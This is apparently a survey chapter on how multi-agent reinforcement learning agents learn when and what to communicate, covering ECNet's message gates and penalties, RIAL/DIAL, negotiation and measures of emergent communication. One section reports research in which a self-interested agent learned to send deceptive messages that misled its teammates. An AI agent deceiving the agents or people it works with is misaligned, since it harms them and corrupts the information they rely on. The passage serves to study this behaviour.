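Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) introduced ECNet in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on a task called Secret, which clearly shows the difference between the two returns. Five agents each choose one of 20 actions at each of 20 steps. One action, the secret, earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The secret stays the same for the whole episode, and only one agent sees it.

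An agent that has to guess is right once in 20 steps on average, so its expected return is 1. A message sent at step 1 arrives in time for step 2. A receiver that understands and remembers it earns 0.05 on average at step 1 and 1 at each of the other 19 steps, or 19.05 in total. One broadcast at step 1 thus raises each receiver's return by 18.05 and the average return by $4 \times 18.05 / 5 = 14.44$. The sender's own return is 20 whether or not it broadcasts.

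The table shows what a broadcast at step 1 does to each return if sending it carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Receivers | Sender's individual return | Shared return |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the message | −0.1 | +14.42 |
| Already know the secret | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| Ignore messages | −0.1 | −0.02 |

The individual return trains the informed agent to stay silent in every case. If receivers follow messages, the shared return trains it to broadcast once and then stop. The shared return also favours broadcasting early, since each step of delay lowers the average return by 0.76.

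But the best number of broadcasts depends on the receivers' memory. If they can use a message only at the step after the sender transmits it, every broadcast raises the average by 0.76, and the informed agent should keep sending.

Without a penalty for sending messages, the individual return gives the informed agent no reason either to send or to stay silent. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) tests what is essentially a two-agent version of Secret with no penalty for messages. One agent sees whether left or right is correct, and each agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and −0.1 otherwise. Pairs that learned their messages from individual rewards did no better than pairs without messages. Under these rewards, a pair without messages earns about 1.45 in total, compared with 2 if both agents know the answer.

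When Yoshida and Taniguchi gave both agents the same reward, the same kind of agent did learn to communicate. But they also changed the task, rewarding the agents only if both chose correctly. Their agents sent a message every time, so they could learn what to say but not when to communicate.

### How a penalty can silence a team

A shared return does not guarantee that communication develops. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that when agents have a common payoff and sending messages doesn't reduce it, there are equilibria with fully informative messages, but also "babbling" equilibria, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. With a penalty for sending messages, agents that would otherwise babble stay silent, because a useless message lowers the return.

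In Secret, sending can be worthwhile even if the receivers understand only a little. Suppose a broadcast raises each receiver's chance of choosing correctly by $\delta$, but only at the next step. It adds $4\delta/5$ to the average return, and a penalty of 0.1 subtracts 0.02. The gate learns to open if $\delta$ is above 0.025, so a message has to raise a receiver's chance from 5% to more than 7.5%. If training subtracts the full penalty after averaging, the chance has to rise above 17.5%. Receivers can reach that accuracy only by practising with messages, and until they do, the penalty pushes the gate closed.

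Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues (2022), in *Over-communicate no more*, found this in a maze task. A speaker sees the whole maze and either sends one of four symbols or stays silent. A listener moves through the maze, seeing at most a few cells ahead. Both receive a reward of 1 if the listener reaches the target within 100 steps. When messages carried no penalty, the pairs learned to solve the main maze. When each message carried a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, speakers sent few messages early in training, and very few pairs learned to reach the target reliably. These agents used Q-learning, so the problem is not specific to REINFORCE.

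Long early episodes may explain much of this. A listener that doesn't yet understand the symbols can wander for 100 steps. Even with a penalty of only 0.01 per message, a speaker that sends at every step loses up to 1 point, the entire reward for success.

Kalinowska and colleagues also tried starting with no penalty and raising it as the pair improved. This restored the success rate, but the agents sent only slightly fewer messages than they did without a penalty. Once a pair had a working code, the agents seldom changed it, even as the penalty grew.

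Making the listener stand still for a step whenever it wanted a message worked better than either kind of penalty. Listeners that could see a few cells ahead asked 2.06 times per episode, close to the two questions they needed, and success did not drop. This version also let the agent that needed the information decide when to ask for it.

The size of the penalty affects what agents learn even when training avoids collapse. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) includes a penalty for messages in the team's objective and varies it tenfold. With lower penalties, agents shared more information and found better joint strategies.

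### ECNet's two returns

ECNet keeps most of IC3Net's design, including the LSTM, the shared weights and the continuous messages learned by backpropagation through the channel. Its main change is to the gate, which Vijay and colleagues train on the mean of all agents' rewards minus a penalty for sending messages. They use the mean to account for how messages affect their recipients.

The paper lists these steps for the REINFORCE version. Each loss has a minus sign because a loss is a quantity that training lowers.

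1. Run episodes with the current policy.
2. Subtract the penalty from the rewards of the agent that sends: $r_{i,t} \leftarrow r_{i,t} - \lambda g_{i,t}$.
3. Compute each agent's individual return $G_{i,t}$ from these rewards.
4. Compute the shared return $\bar{G}_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i G_{i,t}$.
5. Compute the action loss from individual returns: $L_a = -\sum_i \sum_t G_{i,t} \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t})$.
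6. Compute the gate loss from the shared return: $L_g = -\sum_i \sum_t \bar{G}_t \log \pi_\theta(g_{i,t})$.
7. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta (L_a + \lambda L_g)$.

Using a different return for each decision makes sense in Secret. An agent's choice among the 20 actions cannot affect its teammates' rewards, so the shared return would only add noise to training that choice. The gate affects almost only teammates' rewards, so it needs the shared return. Separate returns make less sense in predator-prey, because a predator that searches a new part of the grid may find prey for the whole team, but its movement is trained only on its own reward.

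The listing differs from the paper's text in several ways that affect how strongly the penalty acts.

The text describes the penalty as part of the gate's reward, but in the listing the penalty also enters the individual returns that train the other actions. Agents could therefore learn to avoid situations in which they would later send a message.

The listing also averages the penalties along with the rewards, which divides each penalty by the number of agents. With five agents and $\lambda = 0.1$, a broadcast lowers the shared return by 0.02. The formula in the text instead subtracts $\lambda$ once for each sender-recipient pair, and it counts the sender as one of the recipients. Taken literally, the formula lowers the return by 0.5 for the same broadcast, which is 25 times as much. A useful first broadcast in Secret raises the return by far more than either amount, but the difference could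 matter for messages with smaller benefits.

In the last step of the algorithm listing, $\lambda$ multiplies the whole gate loss, which the paper's text does not mention. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 shrinks the gate's updates to a tenth, and the 0.005 used in one predator-prey experiment shrinks them to 1/200, though an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates could undo some of this. With $\lambda = 0$, the gate would not learn at all, so the paper's comparison with an unpenalised gate must have used a different update. The listing also omits the learned baseline of A2C, the actor-critic method that the paper names as its training algorithm.

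### Keeping messages in use

Vijay and colleagues found that penalised agents often stopped communicating before they had learned to construct meaningful messages. Their main remedy was to apply the penalty in only half of the training episodes. Each agent's observation includes a flag showing whether the current episode has a penalty, so an agent can learn to keep its gate open when there is no penalty and to communicate selectively when there is one.

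The episodes without a penalty remove the pressure on senders to stay silent while receivers still ignore messages. They also give senders and receivers practice. Agents use the same weights in both kinds of episode, so what they learn about message content carries over to the episodes with a penalty. In Secret, alternating the two kinds of episode raised the receivers' return for both networks on which the paper reports this test. For one combination of network and gate, the agents stopped communicating without this alternation.

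The other remedy was message forwarding, which repeats the last message a receiver got whenever no new one arrives. In Secret, a single broadcast then supplies the answer at every later step, even if the receiver's memory is poor, so the gate can close after the first message without losing much.

Forwarding helped in most of the Secret experiments but had mixed effects in predator-prey. A TarMAC network, in which receivers learn which messages to attend to, failed to train without forwarding but was the best system with it. CommNet did better without forwarding. Forwarding may not always help because a message about a teammate's position soon becomes outdated, although one about the location of stationary prey remains true.

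### A gate that learns through its receivers

Vijay and colleagues also trained gates without REINFORCE, using a method called Gumbel-Softmax. The network computes a score for "send" and a score for "stay silent", written $x_1$ and $x_2$. Training adds random noise $\xi_k$ from the Gumbel distribution to each score and computes

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\left((x_k + \xi_k)/\tau\right)}{\exp\left((x_1 + \xi_1)/\tau\right) + \exp\left((x_2 + \xi_2)/\tau\right)}.$$

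Picking the option with the larger $y_k$ selects each option with its softmax probability. The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the $y_k$ come to 0 and 1. ECNet uses the straight-through version, in which the gate is exactly 0 or 1 when the agents act, but training calculates gradients as if it were the smooth value $y_1$.

Since the gate multiplies the message, backpropagation through the channel can now reach the gate as well. Apart from the penalty, the signal at sender $i$'s gate comes from the receivers' action losses:

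$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{t} G_{j,t}\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_j(a_{j,t})}{\partial g_i}.$$

The gate gets credit for helping its receivers even without averaged returns. Each receiver's contribution to the training signal is weighted by its own return, so the signal leaves out the returns of agents that the message never reached. It also misses some benefits that the shared return would include. If a message leads one robot to open a door for another, and only the second robot earns a reward, the first robot's return gives the message no credit.

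The gradient is also an approximation. In the earlier scout and receiver example, the receiver goes the right way with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ if it hears the scout and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the message is worth 0.23. Backpropagation uses the slope of $\sigma(g)$ instead of this difference. The slope is 0.20 when the gate is open and 0.25 when it is closed, both close to 0.23. If the receiver responds four times as strongly, the message is worth 0.48, but the slope is 0.07 with the gate open and 1.0 with it closed. A penalty of 0.1 would then push an open gate towards closing, even though the message is worth almost five times the penalty. REINFORCE doesn't have this bias, because it compares the returns that followed sending and silence, but its updates are noisier.

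### Results on Secret

Vijay and colleagues count a message once for each recipient, so one broadcast to 4 teammates counts as 4 messages, and broadcasting at 19 steps counts as 76. The table gives results for CommNet and for TarMAC-Sigmoid, their variant of TarMAC that weighs each incoming message separately. The unpenalised gate follows IC3Net's design.

| Gate | Network | Receivers' return | Messages from informed agent | Messages from each receiver |
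|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | CommNet | 18.98 | 76 | 76 |
| | TarMAC-Sigmoid | 17.93 | 76 | 76 |
| REINFORCE, no penalty | CommNet | 18.13 | 51.7 | 39.8 |
| | TarMAC-Sigmoid | 18.08 | 63.9 | 46.1 |
| REINFORCE, penalty 0.1 | CommNet | 15.50 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| | TarMAC-Sigmoid | 17.12 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, penalty 0.01 | CommNet | 12.32 | 2.5 | 0 |
| | TarMAC-Sigmoid | 12.68 | 3.4 | 0.07 |

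CommNet with open gates nearly reached the maximum of 19.05. With TarMAC-Sigmoid, the penalised REINFORCE gate cut the informed agent's messages by 91% and stopped the receivers, which have nothing to report, from sending any. The receivers' return fell by 0.8, less than the variation between runs. The gate learned roughly the policy that the shared return favours, averaging 1.6 broadcasts per episode.

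The same gate did worse on CommNet, where the informed agent sent 3.35 messages on average. Since a broadcast counts as 4 messages, the agent must have stayed silent in at least 16% of episodes. Receivers earn about 1 in a silent episode and at most 19.05 otherwise, so their average return was at most about 16.1. The reported 15.50 is close to that limit, which suggests most of the loss came from silent episodes. The same calculation for the Gumbel-Softmax gate on CommNet gives 12.1, close to the reported 12.32.

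These silent episodes were mistakes even with the penalty, because silence lowers the average return by 14.4 and avoids a penalty of at most 0.5. The penalised gates had learned to send rarely, but they did not reliably send a message when one was needed. Ordinary TarMAC did worst, with receivers' returns of 12.62 for REINFORCE and 4.58 for Gumbel-Softmax.

Without a penalty, the gate sent 64 messages, and Vijay and colleagues conclude from this that a penalty is essential. With IC3Net's design, nothing trains the gate to close, because sending a message in Secret doesn't change the sender's own return.

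### Results on predator-prey

The predator-prey task has 10 agents on a 20×20 grid, as in the largest of Singh and colleagues' experiments, but it uses a different reward. Each predator earns 1 for every step it spends on the prey. An episode succeeds only if all ten are on the prey at the same time within 80 steps. With open gates, an agent sends 711 messages per episode (79 broadcasts to 9 teammates).

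| Gate | Penalty | Network | Success | Return | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | – | Independent agents | 14% | 19.8 | 0 |
| Always open | 0 | CommNet | 79% | 45.3 | 711 |
| | 0 | TarMAC | 81% | 46.2 | 711 |
| REINFORCE | 0.005 | CommNet | 30% | 27.9 | 60 |
| | 0.005 | TarMAC | 66% | 40.9 | 72 |
| | 0.1 | CommNet | 37% | 33.8 | 6 |
| | 0.1 | TarMAC | 31% | 27.4 | 4 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 0.001 | CommNet | 50% | 37.5 | 89 |
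| | 0.001 | TarMAC | 83% | 46.8 | 182 |
| | 0.01 | CommNet | 59% | 44.0 | 25 |
| | 0.01 | TarMAC | 21% | 22.4 | 7 |

The paper's main claim, a 75% cut in messages without loss of performance, comes from TarMAC with a Gumbel-Softmax gate and a penalty of 0.001. That system sent 182 messages instead of 711 and succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 81% with open gates. The system did not train its gate on averaged returns, so this result is not evidence for averaging.

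The REINFORCE gates, which did use the shared return, all lowered the success rate. The best of them cut messages by 90% and succeeded 66% of the time, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. It let through fewer than half as many messages as the best Gumbel-Softmax gate. A weaker penalty might have allowed more messages and a higher success rate, but the paper reports no REINFORCE gate that let through about as many messages as that Gumbel-Softmax gate.

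Fewer messages did not always lower performance. CommNet with a Gumbel-Softmax gate did better at the higher penalty, where it kept 97% of the open-gate return with under 4% of the messages. Its success rate still fell from 79% to 59%, because a single straggler makes an episode fail.

### Choosing whom to address

A pairwise gate lets an agent decide separately whether to send a message to each teammate. ECNet computes these gates with a small network that takes as input the current observation and some information about each possible recipient. Training is otherwise the same, with one gate $g_{ij}$ for each pair.

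Vijay and colleagues tested pairwise gates on Secret Pairs, which has six agents in three pairs. One agent in each pair knows which of five actions earns a reward, and that action changes every five steps. The ideal sender therefore sends four messages per episode, all to its partner. They kept the gates open in episodes without a penalty and found that this helped.

The best system, CommNet with a Gumbel-Softmax gate, learned the right connections. Only the informed agents sent messages, and each messaged only its partner. But they sent 10.7 messages per episode, more than twice the number they needed. The gate's only input is the current observation, so it has no record of whether the agent has already passed on the latest secret.

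The reported returns are hard to interpret because the figures given for receivers may be averages over all six agents. The paper lists 15.96 for this system, 15.04 for CommNet with a REINFORCE gate, and 11.97 for TarMAC with a Gumbel-Softmax gate, which sent no messages. Receivers that only guess among five actions for 20 steps should earn about 4. If the three receivers earn 4 and the other three agents earn 20, the average is 12, which is close to TarMAC's figure. If the figures do cover all six agents, the TarMAC receivers did no better than guessing, and the receivers in the best system earned about 12.

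### Learned and random gates

In the fourth task, dynamic cooperative navigation, each of two agents has to reach a destination that only the other can see, and the destinations sometimes move. Vijay and colleagues included gates that open at random to test whether a team needs to learn when to communicate or can adapt to receiving fewer messages.

| Gate | Steps needed | Share of steps with a message |
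|---|---|---|
| Always open (CommNet) | 14.80 | 100% |
| REINFORCE, penalty 0.2 | 16.35 | 29% |
| REINFORCE, penalty 0.4 | 17.85 | 16% |
| Gumbel-Softmax, penalty 0.1 | 18.72 | 30% |
| Random | 18.65 | 50% |
| Random | 22.17 | 30% |
| Random | 29.40 | 15% |

The comparison with random gates is the clearest evidence that ECNet's gates learn when a message matters. When agents sent messages at about 30% of steps, they needed nearly six fewer steps with the REINFORCE gate than with a random gate. At about 15%, they needed more than eleven fewer. The REINFORCE gate also did better than the Gumbel-Softmax gate at almost the same rate of sending.

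The paper also compares ECNet with ETCNet, from *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020), which needed 16.5 steps and sent messages at 46% of them. ECNet took slightly fewer steps and sent fewer messages, but the two systems started from different networks. ETCNet took only 0.3 more steps than its own full-communication version (16.2), while ECNet took 1.55 more than its own. ETCNet's learned gate probably helped, since random sending at 50% took about two steps longer, although Vijay and colleagues argue that random sending could nearly replace the gate.

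REINFORCE gates did better than Gumbel-Softmax gates with two agents here and with five in Secret, but the best gate with ten agents in predator-prey used Gumbel-Softmax. This pattern is consistent with averaging adding more noise as teams grow. However, the tasks also differ in many other ways, including their penalties, so three results are not enough to show that team size explains the difference.

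### Prices and budgets

A penalty on messages discourages agents from sending them but does not determine how many they send. *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) criticises penalties for this, since a designer with limited bandwidth needs to fix the number of messages. In ETCNet, a bandwidth limit of 170 bits per second allows agents to send at about half of their steps, and the method derives a penalty threshold from this limit.

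Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, train REINFORCE gates towards a chosen budget in three phases. They first hold the gate open until the team succeeds often enough. They then let the gate learn but reward sending, so that it doesn't close at once. Finally, they penalise the distance between the share of steps with a message and the budget. (As printed, their formula would reward agents for exceeding the budget, presumably because of a sign error.)

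The staged training avoided most of the losses that ordinary learned gates caused. In cooperative predator-prey on a 5×5 grid, agents with discrete messages earned 2.18 when they always sent, 0.94 with an ordinary gate, and 2.07 with staged training. On the medium traffic junction, agents trained with a 30% budget sent messages at 26% of steps, and success fell only from 95.9% to 93.1%. However, Karten and colleagues report that the penalty weights worked only within narrow ranges, outside which training did not meet the budget. They did not compare individual with shared returns.

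### The missing comparison

None of ECNet's experiments isolates the effect of the shared return. The comparison with an IC3Net gate changes the return but also adds a penalty. Isolating the effect would take two runs with the same network, penalty and individual returns for movement, where the gate learns from the individual return in one run and the shared return in the other.

Averaging also divides the penalty by the number of agents, so a third run could give the individual-return gate a penalty of $\lambda/n$. These runs should need little programming. The `mean_ratio` setting in IC3Net's published code already switches between the two kinds of reward, though it would have to be changed to apply only to the gate.

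In Secret, the gradient implies that a gate trained on the individual return should close in penalised episodes, however small the penalty, and leave the receivers with a return of about 1. Alternating penalised and unpenalised episodes would not prevent this, because opening the gate does not raise the individual return even when there is no penalty. The result in predator-prey is harder to predict, since a message might sometimes lead to a reply that helps the sender.

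Later work has come close to this comparison but has not made it in full. Kaman's 2026 rerun of IC3Net used individual returns but no penalty. The closest match is *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), which studied language models. With the same messaging tools and the same penalty for generated text, the success rate was 93% with a team reward and 13% with individual rewards. However, these agents have no separate gate.

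*Ask on Demand* (2026) trains a separate gate on both kinds of reward. Three language-model agents work on the same task in separate copies of the environment, and each can ask to consult a teammate's records. The gate, a small language model, approves or refuses each request. To train it, the researchers return the whole team to the moment of a request and run the rest of the task at least five times with the request approved and five times with it refused. Comparing these runs directly estimates the difference between sending and silence that appears in the gate's gradient. Requests that raise the reward are labeled "approve", as are requests that leave it unchanged but reduce the remaining computation. The gate then learns to predict these labels, without REINFORCE.

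On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents succeeded 45.5% of the time when the labels came from the team's reward. When the labels came from the asking agent's own reward, they succeeded 42.5% of the time, the same rate as agents that did not communicate. The team's reward also gave better results on AppWorld, a set of tasks that span several apps. The 3-point gap on WebShop is larger than the standard deviation between runs with the team's reward, which was about 1.7 points, but there were only three runs for each gate. The gate also controls requests for help rather than volunteered information. An agent that asks for help usually benefits from the answer itself, so its own reward already includes part of the message's value. The individual reward may include none of that value when an agent volunteers information, as in Secret.

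## How reward sharing shapes what agents say

Agents learn whether to send a message more easily than they learn what to say, at least when messages are discrete symbols with no preset meaning. Two agents have to settle on the same code, and neither gains from it until the other uses it.

### Neither agent can start alone

Suppose the scout from the earlier example reports the prey's side with the symbol *A* or *B*, and both agents earn 1 if the receiver then picks the correct side. Let $x$ be the probability that the scout follows the code "*A* for left, *B* for right", and let $y$ be the probability that the receiver does. If the prey is equally often on each side, the expected reward and its derivatives are

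$$R = xy + (1-x)(1-y), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} = 2y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial y} = 2x - 1.$$

When both agents choose at random, $x = y = 0.5$ and both derivatives are zero. The scout gains nothing from sending clear symbols to a receiver that ignores them, and the receiver gains nothing from following meaningless symbols.

In this game, a little noise is enough to start learning. If $y$ drifts up to 0.51, the scout's gradient becomes positive, and as $x$ rises, the receiver's gradient grows too. But Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in some tasks the agents stay stuck. Suppose the prey is on the left 70% of the time. Without messages, the receiver does best by always going left. When it hears *B*, going right is better only if the prey is more likely to be on the right,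 which requires $0.3x > 0.7(1-x)$, or $x > 0.7$. (Below 0.3, the same code works with the symbols swapped.) Between 0.3 and 0.7, the receiver learns to ignore the symbols, and the scout's gradient is zero. An entropy bonus makes this worse by pulling $x$ back towards 0.5.

All of this happens even with a fully shared reward.

### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of training agents to send messages, both using the same team reward.

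Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats messages as actions. Each agent's network estimates the value of every physical action and every message, and Q-learning adjusts these estimates using the team's rewards. An agent learns whether a message is useful only by sending it and observing the team's reward.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) backpropagates through the communication channel, even though the final messages are discrete. During training, the sender outputs a real number $m$, and the receiver gets $\sigma(m + \text{noise})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The receiver's error flows back to the sender through this number. After training, the sender transmits 1 if $m > 0$ and 0 otherwise. Because of the noise, the sender learns to keep $m$ well away from zero, so rounding it to one bit loses little.

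One of the tasks was a riddle in which a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch each day. The prisoner can see the switch, set it for the next visitor, and announce that everyone has been in the room. The team earns 1 for a correct announcement and −1 for a wrong one. With three prisoners, both methods learned the best policy, and DIAL with shared weights was fastest. With four, DIAL with shared weights did best, while RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents without messages.

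The gap was wider in two games with handwritten digits. In one, two agents exchanged a bit at a time and then had to name each other's digit. DIAL with shared weights learned a binary code for the digits, and RIAL failed to learn. In the other, each agent could send one bit, describing either its digit's colour or its parity (odd or even), and parity was worth twice as much. DIAL again did much better, and RIAL moved back and forth between poor codes.

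Foerster and colleagues explain RIAL's difficulty with a smaller game. The sender sees a bit $s_1$, the receiver sees a bit $s_2$ and picks an action $a$, and the team earns $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a}$. Until the receiver uses the message, every symbol is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so the sender's average error is zero whatever it sends. DIAL's gradient also depends on what the receiver saw and did, so the positive and negative cases need not cancel. DIAL requires the receiver's network to be slightly sensitive to messages, which a network with random starting weights usually is.

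RIAL remains in use because agents don't need access to one another's networks. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) trains independent speakers and listeners this way, with an entropy bonus to keep the speaker trying new combinations of symbols. Learned protocols still often need a lot of experience because sparse, noisy rewards make it hard to assign credit to messages, according to *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025).

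### Negotiation with separate and summed rewards

RIAL and DIAL differ in how they assign credit to messages. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) keeps the training method fixed and changes the reward instead. Two agents divide up a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each has its own hidden values for the items. They take turns making proposals until one accepts, and both get nothing if they run out of turns.

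The agents could have two channels. One shows each proposal to the other agent, which can accept it as it stands. The other carries strings of arbitrary symbols. Game theorists call these messages cheap talk, meaning that they carry no penalty, commit the sender to nothing and may be untruthful. All agents learned with REINFORCE, self-interested ones from their own rewards and prosocial ones from the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows their joint reward as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 runs.

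| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Self-interested agents did not benefit from the symbols. They mostly repeated one symbol and took turns claiming every item. They did learn to bargain through visible proposals, which directly affect what each agent gets.

Prosocial agents came close to the maximum with symbols alone. To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each agent's hidden values from the conversation. The classifiers were right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second but only 26% for the agent that moved first, compared with 20% by chance. The pair had divided the work, with the second agent reporting its values and the first comparing them with its own and proposing a split. With self-interested agents, the classifiers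 did little better than chance for either agent.

Most of the gain from sharing rewards did not depend on messages, however. Without a channel, summing the rewards raised the joint score from 77% to 95%, because the summed reward also trains the agents' proposals. Letting the agents send symbols added another 4 points. The prosocial agents used cheap talk and the self-interested ones didn't, but the experiment did not test how agents would behave if only their messages were trained on the summed reward.

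Cao and colleagues suggest that self-interested agents might do better in repeated games, where an agent could punish a partner for lying.

Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent in a mixed community and let it see who its partner was. It got 95% to 100% of its highest possible reward when paired with prosocial members.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found a similar difference in language models. In their Trust-and-Split game, two models divide coins. Each round, a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines how much the coins are worth to each model, and each sends one message before proposing a split. Models trained on their own reward averaged 27.5, while models trained on the sum of both rewards averaged 49.9. The models already knew English, so a common language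 was not enough to make them cooperate.

To get cooperation without making the models easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces agent 1's advantage $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. Agent 1 gets credit for helping agent 2 if agent 1 has itself been doing well. If it has been doing badly, the sign flips and training discourages the help. The trained models earned more together than models trained on their own rewards, and they held up against greedy partners.

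### When one agent stops sharing

After a cooperative team had learned a code for communicating, Blumenkamp and Prorok changed one agent's reward, and that agent learned to manipulate its teammates. They kept the other agents' policies fixed at first. The messages were continuous vectors rather than symbols.

In the two coverage tasks, six agents earn rewards for entering cells that no agent has visited. In path planning, 16 agents must reach their own goals, and only one can occupy a cell at a time. The table gives average returns, with the cooperative agents first and the self-interested agent second.

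| Stage | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| One self-interested agent, unable to send | 58.6 / 45.5 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 28.0 / 17.8 |
| One self-interested agent, able to send | 45.6 / 103.7 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 8.9 / 37.7 |
| After the others resume learning | 60.8 / 32.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

The self-interested agent more than doubled its return when it could send messages, but this reduced the others' returns. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct a cooperative agent's observations from its messages. When they applied the network to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced false observations. Even if the agent had simply switched to a different code, its teammates still interpreted messages using the old one, and their own estimates of which cells had been covered became wrong.

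Deception helped the self-interested agent only because a cell claimed by one agent was lost to the others. The training did not reward deception itself. In a version where the agents worked in separate areas and did not compete for cells, the self-interested agent's messages made no difference to performance.

The effect also depended on the receivers being unable to learn. Once the teammates resumed training, they recovered most of their losses, and the self-interested agent ended up earning less reward than it had when it could not send messages.

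### Messages that look informative

A message can carry information that nobody uses. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where they change what the receiver does. Many studies measured only signalling, for example through speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

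$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m) \log \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

It is zero if the message tells us nothing about the action.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents with REINFORCE on one-step games. Both agents saw a new random payoff table each round, exchanged symbols and then acted. Each learned from its own payoff. Speaker consistency was clearly above zero, so one agent seemed to be announcing its next move. The researchers then changed parts of the training to find out why.

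| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols replace every message before it arrives | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were just as consistent when the other agent never received them, so the agents cannot have learned them in order to communicate. The consistency arose because the same hidden layers were used to choose actions and produce messages. To choose an action, those layers have to separate situations by which action is best, so the messages also vary with the best action, even if the message output's own weights are random.

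The receivers gained little from the messages because they could already predict the other agent's action from the payoff table. Changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's choice in 89% of games with two actions and in nearly all games with eight.

Lowe and colleagues turned that check into a test of listening called the causal influence of communication. It holds the receiver's observation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn and measures how much the receiver's action probabilities change. Averages over many games can miss this effect. If *A* should make the receiver go left in half the games and right in the other half, *A* and "left" will look unrelated even when the receiver follows every message perfectly.

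Comparing the rewards of teams trained with and without a channel also gives good evidence. Blanking a trained team's messages is less reliable, since the unfamiliar input can disrupt a network even if it never used the messages. By this standard, the classifiers of Cao and colleagues show signalling, and the higher joint reward suggests that the other agent listened.

### Training agents to signal and to listen

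Eccles and colleagues turned signalling and listening into training objectives. Their agents learned independently, as in RIAL, with an extra loss for each side.

The signalling loss encourages a speaker to use many symbols overall but to choose fairly predictably in any one situation. If $\mathcal{H}(m)$ is the entropy of its messages across all situations and $\mathcal{H}(m \mid h)$ the entropy given its history $h$, the loss for a single situation is

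$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda\, \mathcal{H}(m) + \left(\mathcal{H}(m \mid h) - \mathcal{H}_{\text{target}}\right)^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight. The target is usually about half the maximum entropy, because pushing $\mathcal{H}(m \mid h)$ all the way to zero gave poor results. The listening loss rewards a listener for acting differently from how it would act without messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid h) - \bar{\pi}(a \mid h')\right|,$$

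where $h'$ is the history with messages removed and $\bar{\pi}$ is a learned estimate of the policy without them.

Neither loss favours useful communication. A speaker could report something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages make a listener perform worse. The losses are meant to get either the speaker or the listener to start using messages, so that the other can learn from the shared reward.

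Eccles and colleagues tested the losses on two tasks with a shared reward. In the digit task, a speaker and a listener each see one handwritten digit, and the listener has to give the sum. In Treasure Hunt, one agent can easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but can't reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. They ran each setting 50 times. A run counts as successful if its reward exceeds 0.2 in the digit task, or 13 in Treasure Hunt, which was the best result in 50 runs without messages.

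| Added losses | Digit task, successful runs | Treasure Hunt, successful runs | Treasure Hunt, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

With REINFORCE and a shared reward alone, no pair learned to communicate in the digit task. Their reward stayed at 0.1, the same as a listener gets by guessing among the ten possible sums. The researchers also tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel better. The speaker's possible gain rose before the listener's with the listening loss, and after it with the signalling loss. This is good evidence that the pairs' difficulty was in starting to communicate.

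The losses did not lead agents to the best code. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the finder reported only whether the rightmost tunnel held treasure, leaving its partner to search the other tunnels if it did not. The partner did listen to the messages. When the researchers replaced them with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the partner reached that tunnel in 36 steps instead of 101.

Telling the listener the right answer is a more direct remedy. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), speaker and listener share a reward of 1 for success. After a failure, the listener finds out which object the speaker meant and learns from the correction, so it can improve even when the team receives no reward. The speaker learns by REINFORCE.

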